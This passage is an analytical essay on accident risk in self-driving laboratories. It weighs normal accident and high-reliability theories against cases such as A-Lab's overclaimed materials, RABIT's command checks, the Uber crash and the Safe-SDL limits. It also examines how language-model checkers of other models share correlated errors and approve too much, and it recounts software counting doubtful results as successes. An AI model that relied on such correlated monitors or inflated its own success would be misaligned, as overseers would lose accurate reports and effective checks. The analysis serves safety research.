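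At three in the morning, one of these overfilled vials begins to heat itself, and the reaction runs away in ten minutes. An alarm goes to the person on call, who needs 45 minutes to arrive. Even if the alarm sounds immediately, that person arrives 35 minutes too late, so a faster drive would not help much.

Logging in remotely is quicker than travelling to the lab. According to Scientific American, when a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts work at A-Lab, a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Ginkgo Automation claims that its support service resolves 80 to 90 percent of system errors remotely. Those errors are probably jams and software faults, and the remaining 10 to 20 percent still need somebody on site. A remote operator can help with a runaway reaction only by using cooling or quenching equipment that the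 designers installed beforehand, which fits Perrow's point that the buffers available in a tightly coupled system are the planned ones.

The night's events combine a slow fault with a fast one. The learning loop took hours to move the laboratory into a region where the chemistry leaves ten minutes to respond, and each part was comprehensible on its own. This seems about as close to a system accident as a small laboratory is likely to come, although a strict reader could call it a failure of one component, the balance, with unusually far-reaching effects. A laboratory staffed 40 hours a week is empty for the other 128, so a fault that occurs at a random time has about a 76 percent chance of occurring when nobody is there.

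### What loosens the coupling

However, most faults in an automated laboratory make it stop. King says that problems a person would correct without thinking can halt an automated workflow, and A-Lab's jams have the same effect. These stops are a nuisance, but they also provide slack, because the laboratory waits for somebody to look at it. The rigidity that Wu and colleagues criticize therefore gives some protection. They want laboratories to detect faults and recover dynamically, sometimes with a person's help. Doing this automatically would save many nights of work, but it would also remove many of the pauses in which people can notice problems. Yao and colleagues judge that robust automatic recovery is still immature, so laboratories keep these pauses for now.

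A halt protects only against faults that the software detects, and the balance in the example raised no error. A halt is also safe only if the samples can tolerate a delay. Powders in crucibles generally can, but a heated mixture may not.

Queues and batches loosen the learning loop directly. If the planner picks all 48 experiments at five o'clock from results that a scientist has checked, the balance still spoils 44 measurements, but those measurements no longer influence what the robots do next. The drawback is that the laboratory spends the night working through a fixed list, as earlier high-throughput laboratories did. Smaller batches let the planner adapt during the night. With four batches of twelve, it would choose 36 experiments from bad data instead of 43, a modest gain unless someone checks the results between batches.

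Small reaction volumes are easier to keep cool because a reaction produces heat in proportion to its volume but loses it through the vessel's surface. Scaling a flask up from 5 millilitres to 5 litres multiplies the volume by 1,000 and the surface by only 100, so each square centimetre has to shed ten times as much heat. Many reactions that would run away in the large flask do not in the small one. In the invented overnight example, a small enough vial might only have got warm.

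Emergency stop buttons loosen coupling less than people tend to assume, because someone must be there to press one. King sensibly wants them to be independent of the planning software, but that doesn't help when the room is empty.

Modular stations are the most thorough remedy available. When a cart's arm fails in Ginkgo's design, other arms can keep working, and a duplicate cart may be able to take over. But a scheduler can fill all of that spare capacity with work. Ginkgo Automation presents maximum use of the instruments as an advantage of its software, and if every cart is always busy, none is free to take over. The carts also share more than the marketing material emphasizes, including a track and a scheduler. A system of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and the scheduler may place any two users' samples next to each other on the track, although neither user has any reason to know what the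 other is working on.

The learning loop will probably get tighter. Scientific American reports that A-Lab already iterates about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and that its staff are installing a furnace that tracks a synthesis as it happens, hoping to adapt experiments while they run. The software would then learn on roughly the same timescale as the reactions, and a wrong reading could change the temperature of a reaction already under way.

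### Does small scale remove the potential for catastrophe?

Perrow cared most about systems that could kill many people. According to a definition quoted in Ohio University's *Book Review*, a system has catastrophic potential if a single accident could kill hundreds of people, or disable or shorten the lives of many thousands. By that standard, a laboratory that works with a few grams of battery electrolyte does not have catastrophic potential.

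In Perrow's account, even a large chemical release becomes a catastrophe only if a spark ignites it or the wind spreads it while people are nearby. The chemical plant at Flixborough, England, exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were on site and many of the townspeople were away shopping. Self-driving laboratories that run overnight benefit in the same way, because although nobody can respond to an accident during those hours, it would also hurt the fewest people then.

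A laboratory that works with small samples can still hold a large inventory of chemicals. A flow reactor with only 8 millilitres in its tube, running at one millilitre a minute, sends nearly a litre into the waste bottle in 16 hours, and the bottles feeding it may hold several litres of solvent. Mobile robots add lithium-ion batteries, which *PREVENT* notes can go into thermal runaway in a fire. The relevant quantity for a fire is everything in the room. Such a fire could easily destroy a building, though it would kill far fewer than hundreds of people.

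For a few kinds of material, small scale gives much less protection. A few grams of the most potent toxins or nerve agents could poison a great many people, although only if there were some way to spread the substance. Small amounts of radioactive material can contaminate a building. Pathogens are the clearest exception because they multiply. In theory, one bacterium that divides every half hour becomes about four billion in 16 hours, the length of one unattended night. If the organism is contagious, an infected technician can carry it home before showing any symptoms.

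The modular facility is loosely coupled, and it is also the design its makers aim most directly at biology. Ginkgo's hardware page lists enclosures for high-containment work among the options available from outside suppliers. It also offers positive-pressure filtration to keep contamination away from samples. Positive pressure pushes air outwards, which suits a sterile protein experiment, but containing a dangerous virus normally requires air to flow in. The carts' main selling point is that they are easy to reassign, and someone who moved one from protein work to virus work would have to remember to change the air pressure.

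### Where each design falls

The fixed robot-arm platform is complex, mostly because everything shares one arm and the planner acts on indirect readings. How tightly it is coupled depends on what it handles. When it mixes salt solutions overnight, it is loosely coupled, like Perrow's universities, because the worst fault would lose a night's work. When it heats sealed vials of reactive mixture overnight, with help 45 minutes away, it is tightly coupled, like his nuclear plants, although an accident would wreck a room rather than a region. A language-model planner free to choose the steps would move the platform further toward the nuclear plants' cell, while a chemist who stayed until the last hot step was finished would move it back.

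The modular facility is complex and loosely coupled, like the research firms on the chart. That rating relies heavily on the manufacturer's account, and it holds only while the managers leave some carts idle. Coupling also depends on the samples, because living cells cannot be left waiting as long as plastic beads. Dangerous organisms would give the facility a potential for catastrophe that neither of the other designs has in ordinary use. Loose coupling would make such an accident less likely but would not reduce the harm it caused.

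The flow reactor is tightly coupled and mostly linear, like a dam. A blocked tube can raise the pressure within seconds, and operators cannot delay the process. But a blockage is an obvious failure, and designers can prepare for it by fitting the pump with a pressure cut-off. Most accidents in flow reactors should therefore be component failure accidents, and the small volume in the hot section should limit their size. The design could become complex if the planner were allowed to choose new reagents as well as new flow rates, because an unfamiliar mixture might form solids or gas in the tube. It could also become complex if a heat exchanger connected the stages, like those that Perrow describes in chemical plants. At 8 millilitres, though, the exchanger would save very little heat, so builders of small flow reactors can leave it out.

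## What has gone wrong in automated laboratories, and which theory predicts it

No published source appears to document a death, a serious injury, a fire or an explosion in a self-driving laboratory. The known failures are smaller. Robot arms have hit equipment, a glass door has broken more than once, and one team has had to correct a well-known set of results.

Laboratory accidents that reach the news seem to happen in ordinary laboratories. In October 2026, for example, a fire at the Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina released radioactive material, according to Report's *Radiation leak recorded after fire at US nuclear lab* (2026). The site had not yet established the cause, and nothing in the account suggests robots were doing the work.

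### Why silence proves little

*A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* notes that no authoritative database records laboratory accidents and near misses. It cites a count of more than 260 accidents in American chemical laboratories since 2001. Most of these hurt or killed someone, so the count must leave out many accidents that hurt nobody.

Even with a good accident count, we could conclude little about self-driving laboratories, because so few exist. The 260 accidents over twenty years average 13 a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 chemical laboratories were open during that time, and that 50 self-driving laboratories have each run for five years. The average rate would be 0.0013 reported accidents per laboratory per year. At that rate, we would expect about 0.3 accidents in the self-driving laboratories' combined 250 years of running, and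 the chance of seeing none would be about 72 percent. If they were four times as dangerous as ordinary laboratories, that chance would still be about 27 percent.

Near misses are even more likely to go unrecorded. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* examines an explosion in a university laboratory run by hand. The day before, people noticed sparks several times in ungrounded metal equipment and heard a crack inside a pressure vessel when someone pressed the button on its gauge, but nobody investigated. The university had not recorded earlier near misses or told other laboratories about them. Automated equipment could keep better records because software can store every command, but a log of button presses would not have included the sound from the vessel.

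Researchers who build automated laboratories rarely publish their failures in a usable form. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* asks them to report the error rate of each step, how their systems fail and whether they recover. *Safe-SDL* claims that documented deployments have had overheated reactions, robot collisions, mixtures of incompatible chemicals and lapses in biological containment. It names no laboratory, date or injury for these, so readers cannot tell whether they were accidents or near misses, or whether several faults combined to cause them. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* likewise refers to "potential accidents".

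Small scale is another reason that few serious accidents are on record. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, says that small quantities of reagents limit the severity of most incidents.

*AI for Science in Space* (2026) distinguishes a valid experiment that does not produce the desired material, an unreliable measurement or mistaken interpretation, and an operational failure such as a blocked line. A valid negative result is ordinary science, not a laboratory failure, and a mistaken interpretation is a wrong scientific result. An operational failure counts as an accident only if it destroys something that matters.

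### Broken doors and colliding arms

The best first-hand account comes from the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, which automates organic chemistry. One robot arm there serves a powder dispenser, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a heated shaker and a hotplate, and students with little programming experience write the scripts that run them. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dispenser's glass door had broken several times because a programmer forgot the command that opens it. A researcher who tried RABIT also described having driven the arm into nearby equipment.

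These are small component failure accidents. Perrow counted procedures and operators among the parts that can fail, and the steps from a missing line in a script to a broken door are easy to follow. Leveson would instead call the broken door a failure of control, because every device obeyed its commands but nothing checked that the door was open.

RABIT supplies that check by intercepting each command and stopping the experiment if the command would break a rule. Eleven rules apply to most laboratories, such as the rule that an arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed. Four are specific to the Hein Lab, such as the rule that liquid can be added to a container only after solid. The team drew the rules from three months of recorded commands, from the laboratory's researchers and from checks already in their scripts. After each command, RABIT also compares the devices' reported state with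 the expected one and stops the experiment if they differ.

The team tested RABIT in three stages because a test that provokes an unsafe movement can itself do damage. They started with a simulator that represented the arm among box-shaped obstacles, then used a testbed of two inexpensive educational robot arms with cardboard and toy versions of the instruments, and finally moved to the real equipment. RABIT caught every violation when they deliberately broke each rule in the simulator and testbed, which mainly shows that they had programmed the rules correctly.

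In a harder test, a collaborator then acted as a naive programmer and introduced errors into working scripts, mostly by adding, deleting or changing a line or two. This produced 16 potentially unsafe changes. RABIT caught 8 at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 with the simulator running alongside. The 12 included all six that could have broken expensive equipment and four of the six that could have damaged walls, platforms or cheap objects, but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals.

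The errors that RABIT missed, at least initially, say more about the two theories than the ones it caught.

- Two arms from different manufacturers collided. The team tried to place both in one coordinate system, but the computed positions were off by 3 centimetres on average. They then let only one arm move at a time, or put an invisible wall in the software between them.
- An arm failed to pick up a vial, and the experiment carried on without one. The gripper had no sensor to show whether it held anything.
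- An arm holding a vial smashed it into the platform, because RABIT had not allowed for the extra length of the vial.
- An arm received an impossible position as one stop on a route around an obstacle. It skipped that stop without reporting an error, went straight to the next one and hit the obstacle. The other arm on the testbed would have halted with an error message.

The skipped stop comes closest to an interaction in Perrow's sense, although the collision isn't hard to understand afterwards. The wrong number led to a collision only because the robot skipped the impossible move instead of halting, and the direct path wasn't clear.

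The detection rate deserves little weight. One person wrote the 16 errors, and the team improved RABIT after seeing which ones it missed. Even if the errors were a random sample, 13 out of 16 would be compatible with a true rate from about 57 to 93 percent. Wattoo and colleagues warn against expecting the same rate in practice. The test's design also favoured single faults, because changing one or two lines at a time seldom produces the coincidences that concerned Perrow.

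The team also visited the Berlinguette Lab, a materials laboratory at the same university. Its staff had stopped using safety sensors because they might malfunction or raise frequent false alarms. The staff told the visitors that the lab needed additional safety measures. This is a rare published example of a self-driving laboratory removing a safeguard, though it is not an accident or a near miss.

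### Faults that raise no alarm

Robot arms in these laboratories mostly run open-loop, meaning that they do not check the results of their own movements. The laboratory is called closed-loop because its planner learns from the final measurement, but the arm gets no information about whether the vial it has just put down is standing in the right place.

LIRA, an inspection system from the University of Liverpool, addresses this with cameras and a vision-language model, which can interpret images and answer questions about them. Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) reports that LIRA locates objects with high accuracy and in a tenth of the time. The added speed helps the laboratory do more work, but it does not measure how many errors the system catches. According to *AI for Science in Space*, LIRA corrects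 only certain errors of position by itself. More complex errors can require a person, and its developers have yet to integrate it with a complete scientific decision loop.

Researchers have also listed the faults they expect. *LabRobFail* sorts simulated failures into five groups with eleven types, including skipped steps, reversed steps, slipping objects and badly aimed grasps. In one case, a robot puts a glass rod into a beaker at the wrong angle, so the mixture is not stirred enough. Wu and colleagues staged three faults for remote operators to fix: a transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. They call dropped objects rare but serious. All of these faults come from simulations or staged tests, so they show what engineers think can go wrong but not how often it does. Like RABIT's test errors, they are also mostly single faults, whereas a system accident involves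 several interacting failures.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an operating laboratory where a software agent takes over after a fault has ended an experiment. The equipment already recovers from the errors its designers anticipated, so only unexpected faults reach the agent. Most are temporary, such as a lost device connection or a slow sensor response, and restarting the platform clears them. These faults are not unexpected in Perrow's stronger sense, because a technician would have little trouble understanding them.

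Faults that raise no error are more worrying. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a checking system for liquid-handling robots, notes that a protocol can be valid code but wrong for its intended test, or a robot can fail to carry out a step while its log shows nothing unusual. Either way, the planner receives bad data. The harm is limited to wrong scientific results unless the data later lead the planner to operate the equipment dangerously.

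*Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed chemistry system that made its target molecule along with a ring-shaped by-product of exactly the same mass. The mass spectrometer checking the product separates molecules by mass and charge, so it initially failed to tell the two apart. The system went on to the next reactions and ended with a complicated mixture. The problem was fixed by adding nuclear magnetic resonance, which is sensitive to how the atoms in a molecule are arranged. *Safe-SDL* regards this as mainly a scientific failure, but it could have been an accident if the by-product had reacted violently in the next step.

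### A-Lab and the new materials

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) presented A-Lab, their laboratory at Berkeley, as a way to make compounds that computers had predicted but nobody had yet produced. According to Chemistry World, they originally reported that A-Lab ran for 17 days without people directing it, did 21 experiments a day and made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71 percent.

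The laboratory used X-ray diffraction to identify what it had made. Atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers, and X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart only at angles θ where nλ = 2d sin θ, with n a whole number. The angles of the strong reflections therefore give the spacing of the layers. Identification can still be uncertain because different crystals can have similar spacings. According to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, a pattern that looks like a new material may come from a mixture of two known crystals.

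Outside chemists soon objected. Palgrave (2024), writing with colleagues at Princeton and University College London, used A-Lab's results to illustrate the problems that can arise when machines look for materials without supervision. Chemistry World reported the critics' conclusion that A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. (Their paper counts 43 claimed materials where the original run reported 41. The difference is probably two further compounds that people made afterwards by regrinding the powders and heating them to a higher temperature.)

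The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in January 2026 with a formal *Author Correction*. They removed one compound because it had mistakenly been in the software's training data. They re-examined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. They also said that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The original paper's title now ends in *accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

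Helix describes the re-examination as finding a 12 percent rate of misattribution. That figure is probably five out of 41, which would be a little harsh, since four of the five were inconclusive and the fifth was removed because it was in the training data. The software looks worse if its errors are counted against only the targets that A-Lab did not make. Without the compound from the training data, A-Lab had 57 targets, of which 36 were confirmed, leaving 21. If the four inconclusive cases were really failures, the software reported success on about one in five of the targets that A-Lab had not made.

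The dispute involves two errors. The software may have misidentified a few materials, and the team claimed more novelty than the work could support. No X-ray instrument can detect the overclaim, because whether a compound is new depends on what other people have already made. Catching it would have taken a thorough search of earlier work and chemists who knew what to look for. The team and its critics still seem to disagree about the identifications. The team's reanalysis was peer reviewed after publication, which is some reason to trust it, although the team was checking its own work.

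This counts as a wrong scientific result. Nobody was in danger, and the laboratory lost no equipment. It is also a clear example of a closed loop failing to detect its own error, partly because such loops tend not to revisit successes. If the software classifies an attempt as a failure, the laboratory can try another recipe and may discover a misclassification. If it wrongly classifies an attempt as a success, the laboratory moves to the next target, so the error tends to survive until somebody outside the loop checks the result. A-Lab produced its results in 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after publication.

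Scientific American has since concluded from the episode that machines can run experiments faster than people, but people still have to verify and interpret the results.

### A fatal accident that investigators took apart

Nobody has published an investigation of a serious accident in a self-driving laboratory. The closest substitute is an accident involving a self-driving car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reconstructs the accident from 48 documents, including the federal investigation.

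The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classing her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each switch it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that there was an emergency. Engineers had added a one-second delay before any emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms. By the end of the delay the software judged that a crash was imminent, and in that situation its designers relied on the human operator to brake. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked away from the road 23 times in the previous three minutes. The car's own Volvo emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was on.

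At 39 miles an hour, the car covered about 21 metres during the 1.2-second delay. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared stops a car from that speed in about 22 metres, so braking at once would have almost stopped it in time. Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear. Without the delay, which was meant to make the car drive more smoothly, the car would probably have missed her.

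This looks very much like a system accident. The classification problem, the delay, the disabled brakes and the distracted operator were each survivable, and Uber's test cars had covered the same route about 50,000 times without killing anyone. But Uber had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and staff who saw a safety problem could not halt the testing. Perrow did not count Bhopal as a system accident because of mistakes of this kind, and a strict reader could exclude this accident too.

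High-reliability researchers would rightly concentrate on those organizational failings. Macrae draws on Perrow, Leveson and Weick and finds structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural causes, so the accident evidently supports more than one theory. The accident's closest counterpart in the laboratory record is at the Berlinguette Lab, where false alarms also led people to weaken a safeguard.

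Robot arms have also hurt people in factories. In 2019, an American worker went inside a machine to fix a laser and closed its interlocked door behind them. The robotic arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which relies on a federal safety record. If the interlock worked as interlocks usually do, closing the door allowed the machine to move. That would make this a component failure accident, since designers have long known about this danger. *La Agente Óptima* guards against something similar by refusing to start experiments during maintenance and rejecting manual setup requests while experiments are running.

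### Scoring the predictions

The tables compare this record with each theory's predictions for a closed-loop laboratory. "Outside support" means that the evidence comes only from the Uber crash.

| Prediction from Perrow's theory | What the record contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Several small faults combine in the worst accidents | Known laboratory losses trace to one missing command or one misread measurement, and none was serious | Weakly against; outside support |
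| People or planners misread the trouble as it happens | A-Lab's software and the synthesis in *Safe-SDL* both took doubtful readings for success | Some support |
| Investigators find earlier warnings in the logs | Nobody has published such an investigation | No evidence |
| Trouble gathers where equipment is shared or close together | Two arms collided on the Hein Lab's testbed, but a collaborator had planted the error | Weak support |
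| Faster running turns more faults into accidents | No accident rates at different speeds | No evidence |
| Better parts and training leave a remainder of accidents | RABIT still missed 3 of 16 errors after its improvements, but these were ordinary slips | No clear evidence |
| Some accidents start in the safety equipment | The Berlinguette Lab's staff reported false alarms and malfunction but no accident | Outside support |
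| People struggle over who may stop a run | A-Lab halts by itself when something jams, and no account describes a dispute | No evidence |
| Individual laboratories go years without a system accident | True so far, as it would also be if the laboratories were simply safe | Uninformative |

| Prediction from high-reliability theory | What the record contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Similar laboratories differ in safety because their staff work differently | Nobody has compared them | No evidence |
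| Laboratories that report more small faults have fewer serious accidents | Nobody collects the reports | No evidence |
| Accidents are rarer where anyone can stop a run | Uber's staff could not halt testing | Outside support |
| Trouble clusters after changes and breaks in practice | The Hein Lab researcher who had hit equipment saw most use for RABIT in building and changing workflows | Weak support |
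| People who only watch screens lose the ability to step in | The Uber operator was inattentive, which is a different problem from lost skill | No clear evidence |
| Checks work better when they use different information | Outside chemists exposed A-Lab's errors, and a simulator that modelled the obstacles caught an error that RABIT's rules had missed | Fairly good support |
| Faster running is safe with spare people and equipment | No relevant comparison | No evidence |
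| Safety declines with pressure on money or time, or when outsiders lose interest | Uber cut its operators and chose Arizona partly for its light regulation | Outside support |
| Reliability falls when the planner enters unfamiliar territory | A-Lab's doubtful identifications concerned compounds new to its prediction platform, but there is no familiar set for comparison | Weak support |

The evidence slightly favors high-reliability theory, but its best-supported prediction, that an independent check catches more, hardly distinguishes it from normal accident theory. Perrow would expect the same, because he warned that safeguards can fail together for one shared reason. The evidence against his central prediction is also weak. Broken doors are easy to trace to one line of code, but recognizing that an accident had several causes takes an investigation, and nobody has carried one out in a self-driving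 laboratory.

The two theories explain several observations equally well. Perrow could say that the Berlinguette Lab's sensors added false signals to an already complicated system, and high-reliability researchers could say that the staff should have repaired the sensors and kept paying attention to their readings. A-Lab's misidentifications fit both Perrow's point about indirect information and high-reliability theory's warning against accepting the most convenient explanation.

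Neither theory predicts the ordinary programming slips that caused most of the damage at the Hein Lab. High-reliability theory comes closest with its prediction about changes, since laboratories that are always prototyping, as Wattoo and colleagues describe them, are always changing. Leveson's approach explains these slips better than either. The door broke because no controller enforced the rule that it must be open, and RABIT is largely a list of such rules.

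Neither theory explains much about A-Lab, either. Perrow treated slack as protection, and A-Lab had plenty, because its results could wait months for review before publication. But the slack did not help until somebody used it to check whether the compounds were new. The organizations that the Berkeley researchers studied had the advantage of obvious failures. An aircraft carrier's crew knows at once when it has lost a jet, but the compounds that A-Lab had wrongly counted as discoveries looked like successes until outsiders examined the data.

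## Do added safeguards prevent accidents or create new ones?

Perrow might have defended the Berlinguette Lab's decision to give up its safety sensors, because he thought safeguards can cause accidents. High-reliability researchers would probably object, since they think overlapping checks, like those on an aircraft carrier's landing settings, help prevent accidents. Leveson would ask whether the hazard is necessary.

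### The dispute over redundancy

Redundancy means having a second part or person ready to do a job if the first one fails. According to Leveson and colleagues, Perrow and Sagan argue that redundancy makes a system more complex and can therefore undermine the safety it is meant to provide. Perrow gives many examples of safety devices that directly caused accidents. A backup can also hide a fault. If a second pump takes over without alerting the operators, they have no reason to inspect the first and will still believe the plant has a backup.

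Backups also encourage people to take risks. The joints in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, one behind the other. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they expected the second ring to hold if the first failed. The first ring's failure led the second to fail, and the shuttle was lost.

Leveson and colleagues think the two camps have different systems in mind. The Berkeley researchers saw checks protect against random failures in loosely coupled organizations. Perrow was writing about design errors in complex, tightly coupled systems, and redundancy does little about those errors. A second thermometer on a heated block helps if the first one breaks. If somebody has set the wrong temperature limit for the chemistry, both thermometers can read correctly without revealing the mistake.

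This distinction is useful but slightly oversimplified, because people with different knowledge can catch design errors, as outside chemists did with A-Lab. The benefit of an extra check depends mostly on how much it differs from existing checks.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two checking programs each miss 5 percent of the dangerous commands that a planner issues. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25 percent of those commands (0.05 × 0.05).

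Now suppose that a tenth of each program's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a wrong entry in a chemical database that both consult. If m is the miss rate and β is the shared fraction, the chance that both miss is about

βm + [(1 − β)m]²

With m = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is 0.005 + 0.045², or about 0.7 percent, nearly three times the 0.25 percent of dangerous commands that would get through if the two programs' misses were independent. A third program using the same database would only reduce the figure to 0.51 percent, and adding more could never bring it below 0.5 percent, so giving one program a different database would do more good.

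The mistake is most serious when people act on the lower figure. A manager who assumes independence expects the second program to cut the number of dangerous commands reaching the equipment to a twentieth, and may schedule twenty times as much dangerous work. With the shared cause, nearly three times as many dangerous commands would then reach the equipment as before the second program was added.

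Checks also stop safe commands. Suppose a laboratory issues 10,000 commands a week, ten of them dangerous, and each checking program wrongly stops 2 percent of the safe ones. One program raises about 200 false alarms a week. Two programs raise nearly 400 if they err on different commands, or about forty for every real alarm. Most staff would soon start approving the stopped commands without reading the alarms.

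### Planners and checkers built on similar models

If a language model plans the experiments, the obvious automatic checker is another language model, because a list of rules like RABIT's covers only what the people who wrote it thought of, and the planner can propose nearly anything. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that a safeguard for a robot with many kinds of task may need an equally broad understanding of safety. The wider the planner's range, the more tempting it is to choose a similar checker, and the larger β is likely to be.

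Similar models could miss the same hazards for several reasons. They learn chemistry from much of the same published text, so if papers seldom mention that two substances react badly, neither model has had much chance to learn it. Developers also sometimes build one model from another. In a laboratory, both may receive the same inventory, and if it lists the wrong solvent, the planner and checker can both reason correctly from that list and still miss a hazard posed by the solvent actually in the bottle.

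*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among the most extreme pairs, two related models from Meta agreed 97 percent of the time, and a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed more than 99 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more, so using the best available model both to do a task and to check it could make the checker less independent.

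Polling a larger group of models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. All fifteen were wrong on 1.6 percent of the questions. If their errors had been independent, and each model had been wrong 40 percent of the time, all fifteen would have failed together on about one question in a million. A laboratory could instead let any one of the fifteen stop a command, but then a false alarm from any of them would stop it too.

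It would be surprising if laboratory safety were an exception, even though legal questions are very different from chemistry and answering a question is different from reviewing someone else's plan.

### AutoLabs, which checks its own protocols

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built AutoLabs, in which a language model checks its own work. A scientist explains an experiment in ordinary language, and the software turns it into instructions for a robot called Big Kahuna (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*). Before anything reaches the robot, the software returns the protocol to the language model with a checklist including units, timing and transfers between plates. It can repeat this until the model is confident that no errors remain. That is a weak stopping rule, because the confidence comes from the same model that made the errors.

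The team tested 20 versions of the software on five experiments of increasing difficulty, running each version ten times. Guided checks made the procedures more correct. Unguided checks were better at catching wrong amounts, but they sometimes added unnecessary water-dispensing steps. The extra water was only inefficient in these tests, but with a reagent that reacts violently with water, the safeguard itself could start a fire.

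Another safeguard let the software look up procedures that people had already validated. This improved one version of the software in nearly all the experiments but made another version worse, because the retrieved text was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted the existing instructions. In Perrow's terms, the added part interacted with the old ones in a way the designers had not expected, though the harm was limited to bad protocols.

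The final version produced instructions that loaded onto the robot every time for four of the five experiments. Instructions that load may still specify the wrong chemistry. The robot fully carried out two of the five experiments.

People also review the protocols before the robot runs them. Results improved considerably when an expert systems engineer worked with AutoLabs, but the expert still overlooked missing stirring speeds, cap settings on the wrong plate, and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. Reviewers of a tidy protocol tend to check the steps it lists and can easily overlook a missing one. Non-experts who answered the software's clarifying questions got less accurate results than the software did alone. Human review is therefore not automatically an independent check, and its value depends on what the reviewer knows.

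*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) treats AutoLabs as part of a shift towards asking whether a whole system can catch errors before they affect physical experiments. The AutoLabs tests partly answer this question for one robot in one laboratory.

### How well models recognize laboratory hazards

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models overlook dangers by giving 33 models 164 laboratory tasks. The tasks included pictures from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models had to identify what was unsafe, explain what could go wrong, and plan what to do. The right plan was to stop and alert someone if the hazard was moderate, and to refuse the task if it was severe. The best model scored 53.7 out of 100 for safety, and people with relevant training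 scored 87.3.

The most useful figure for choosing a checker is how often it underrates a moderate or severe hazard. The trained people underrated 5.5 percent of these hazards, close to the 5 percent in the example above. The best model underrated 22.9 percent, and one model underrated all of them. If two checkers as good as the best model shared a tenth of their misses, both would underrate the same hazard about 6.5 percent of the time, slightly worse than one trained person.

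Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so current scores may well be higher. Trained staff also cannot help overnight if none are on duty.

Choosing a checker by its quiz results would be a mistake. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered 73.2 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly but scored 41.7 and 51.2 for safety when they had to find hazards and plan for themselves. Models also tended to overlook clear glassware and attend to opaque objects with strong contrast. In a laboratory full of glass vials, a planner and a checker could both miss the same one, which makes this a plausible common cause of failure.

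The models' safety performance also fell substantially when Sun and colleagues removed explicit safety rules from the instructions. The AutoLabs team found that a language model tends to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation gets longer, so they divided the work among several agents. A checker that starts afresh for each command would avoid this problem, but it would have no record of the robot's earlier actions.

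Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the plans. It gave its own plans an average of 78.4, although only 32.9 percent of them matched the plans that experts had written. It does not seem to have favoured its own plans, because it graded other models' plans about as generously. Plans from a model made by the company Moonshot averaged 65.0, and 15.2 percent of them matched the experts'. Plans written by people averaged 88.4, and 85.4 percent matched. A plan can differ from an expert's and still be safe, so part of the gap may be harmless, but a laboratory that let one language model approve another's plans would probably approve too many.

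### Safe-SDL and limits outside the model

*Safe-SDL* cites language models' poor benchmark results as a reason to enforce safety outside the model. Separate software stores the operational design domain as a list of inequalities, cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures and robot positions. For example, c(x) = T − 80 keeps a temperature T at or below 80 °C. Before each operation, the software locks the equipment involved, simulates the operation and tests the result against the limits. The equipment acts only if the result is within them, and sensors then confirm the outcome.

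In the example from *Safe-SDL*, a planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the reactor will reach 300 °C, so the software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts.

A control barrier function applies the limits while an experiment is running. Suppose a heated block must stay below 80 °C. The rule lets the block approach its limit only at a rate proportional to the remaining margin:

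dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T)

The block may therefore warm quickly at first and must level off near 80 °C. To take made-up numbers, suppose the block needs 100 joules to warm by one degree and loses 0.1 watts for every degree above a room at 20 °C. The reaction adds q watts of heat. With γ = 0.005 per second, the heater's power P must satisfy

P ≤ 0.1(T − 20) + 0.5(80 − T) − q

If the planner's command is 20 watts and q is zero, the software allows the full 20 watts up to 45 °C, 14 watts at 60 °C, and 6 watts at 80 °C. The method's main attraction is that it changes the command only as much as the limit requires.

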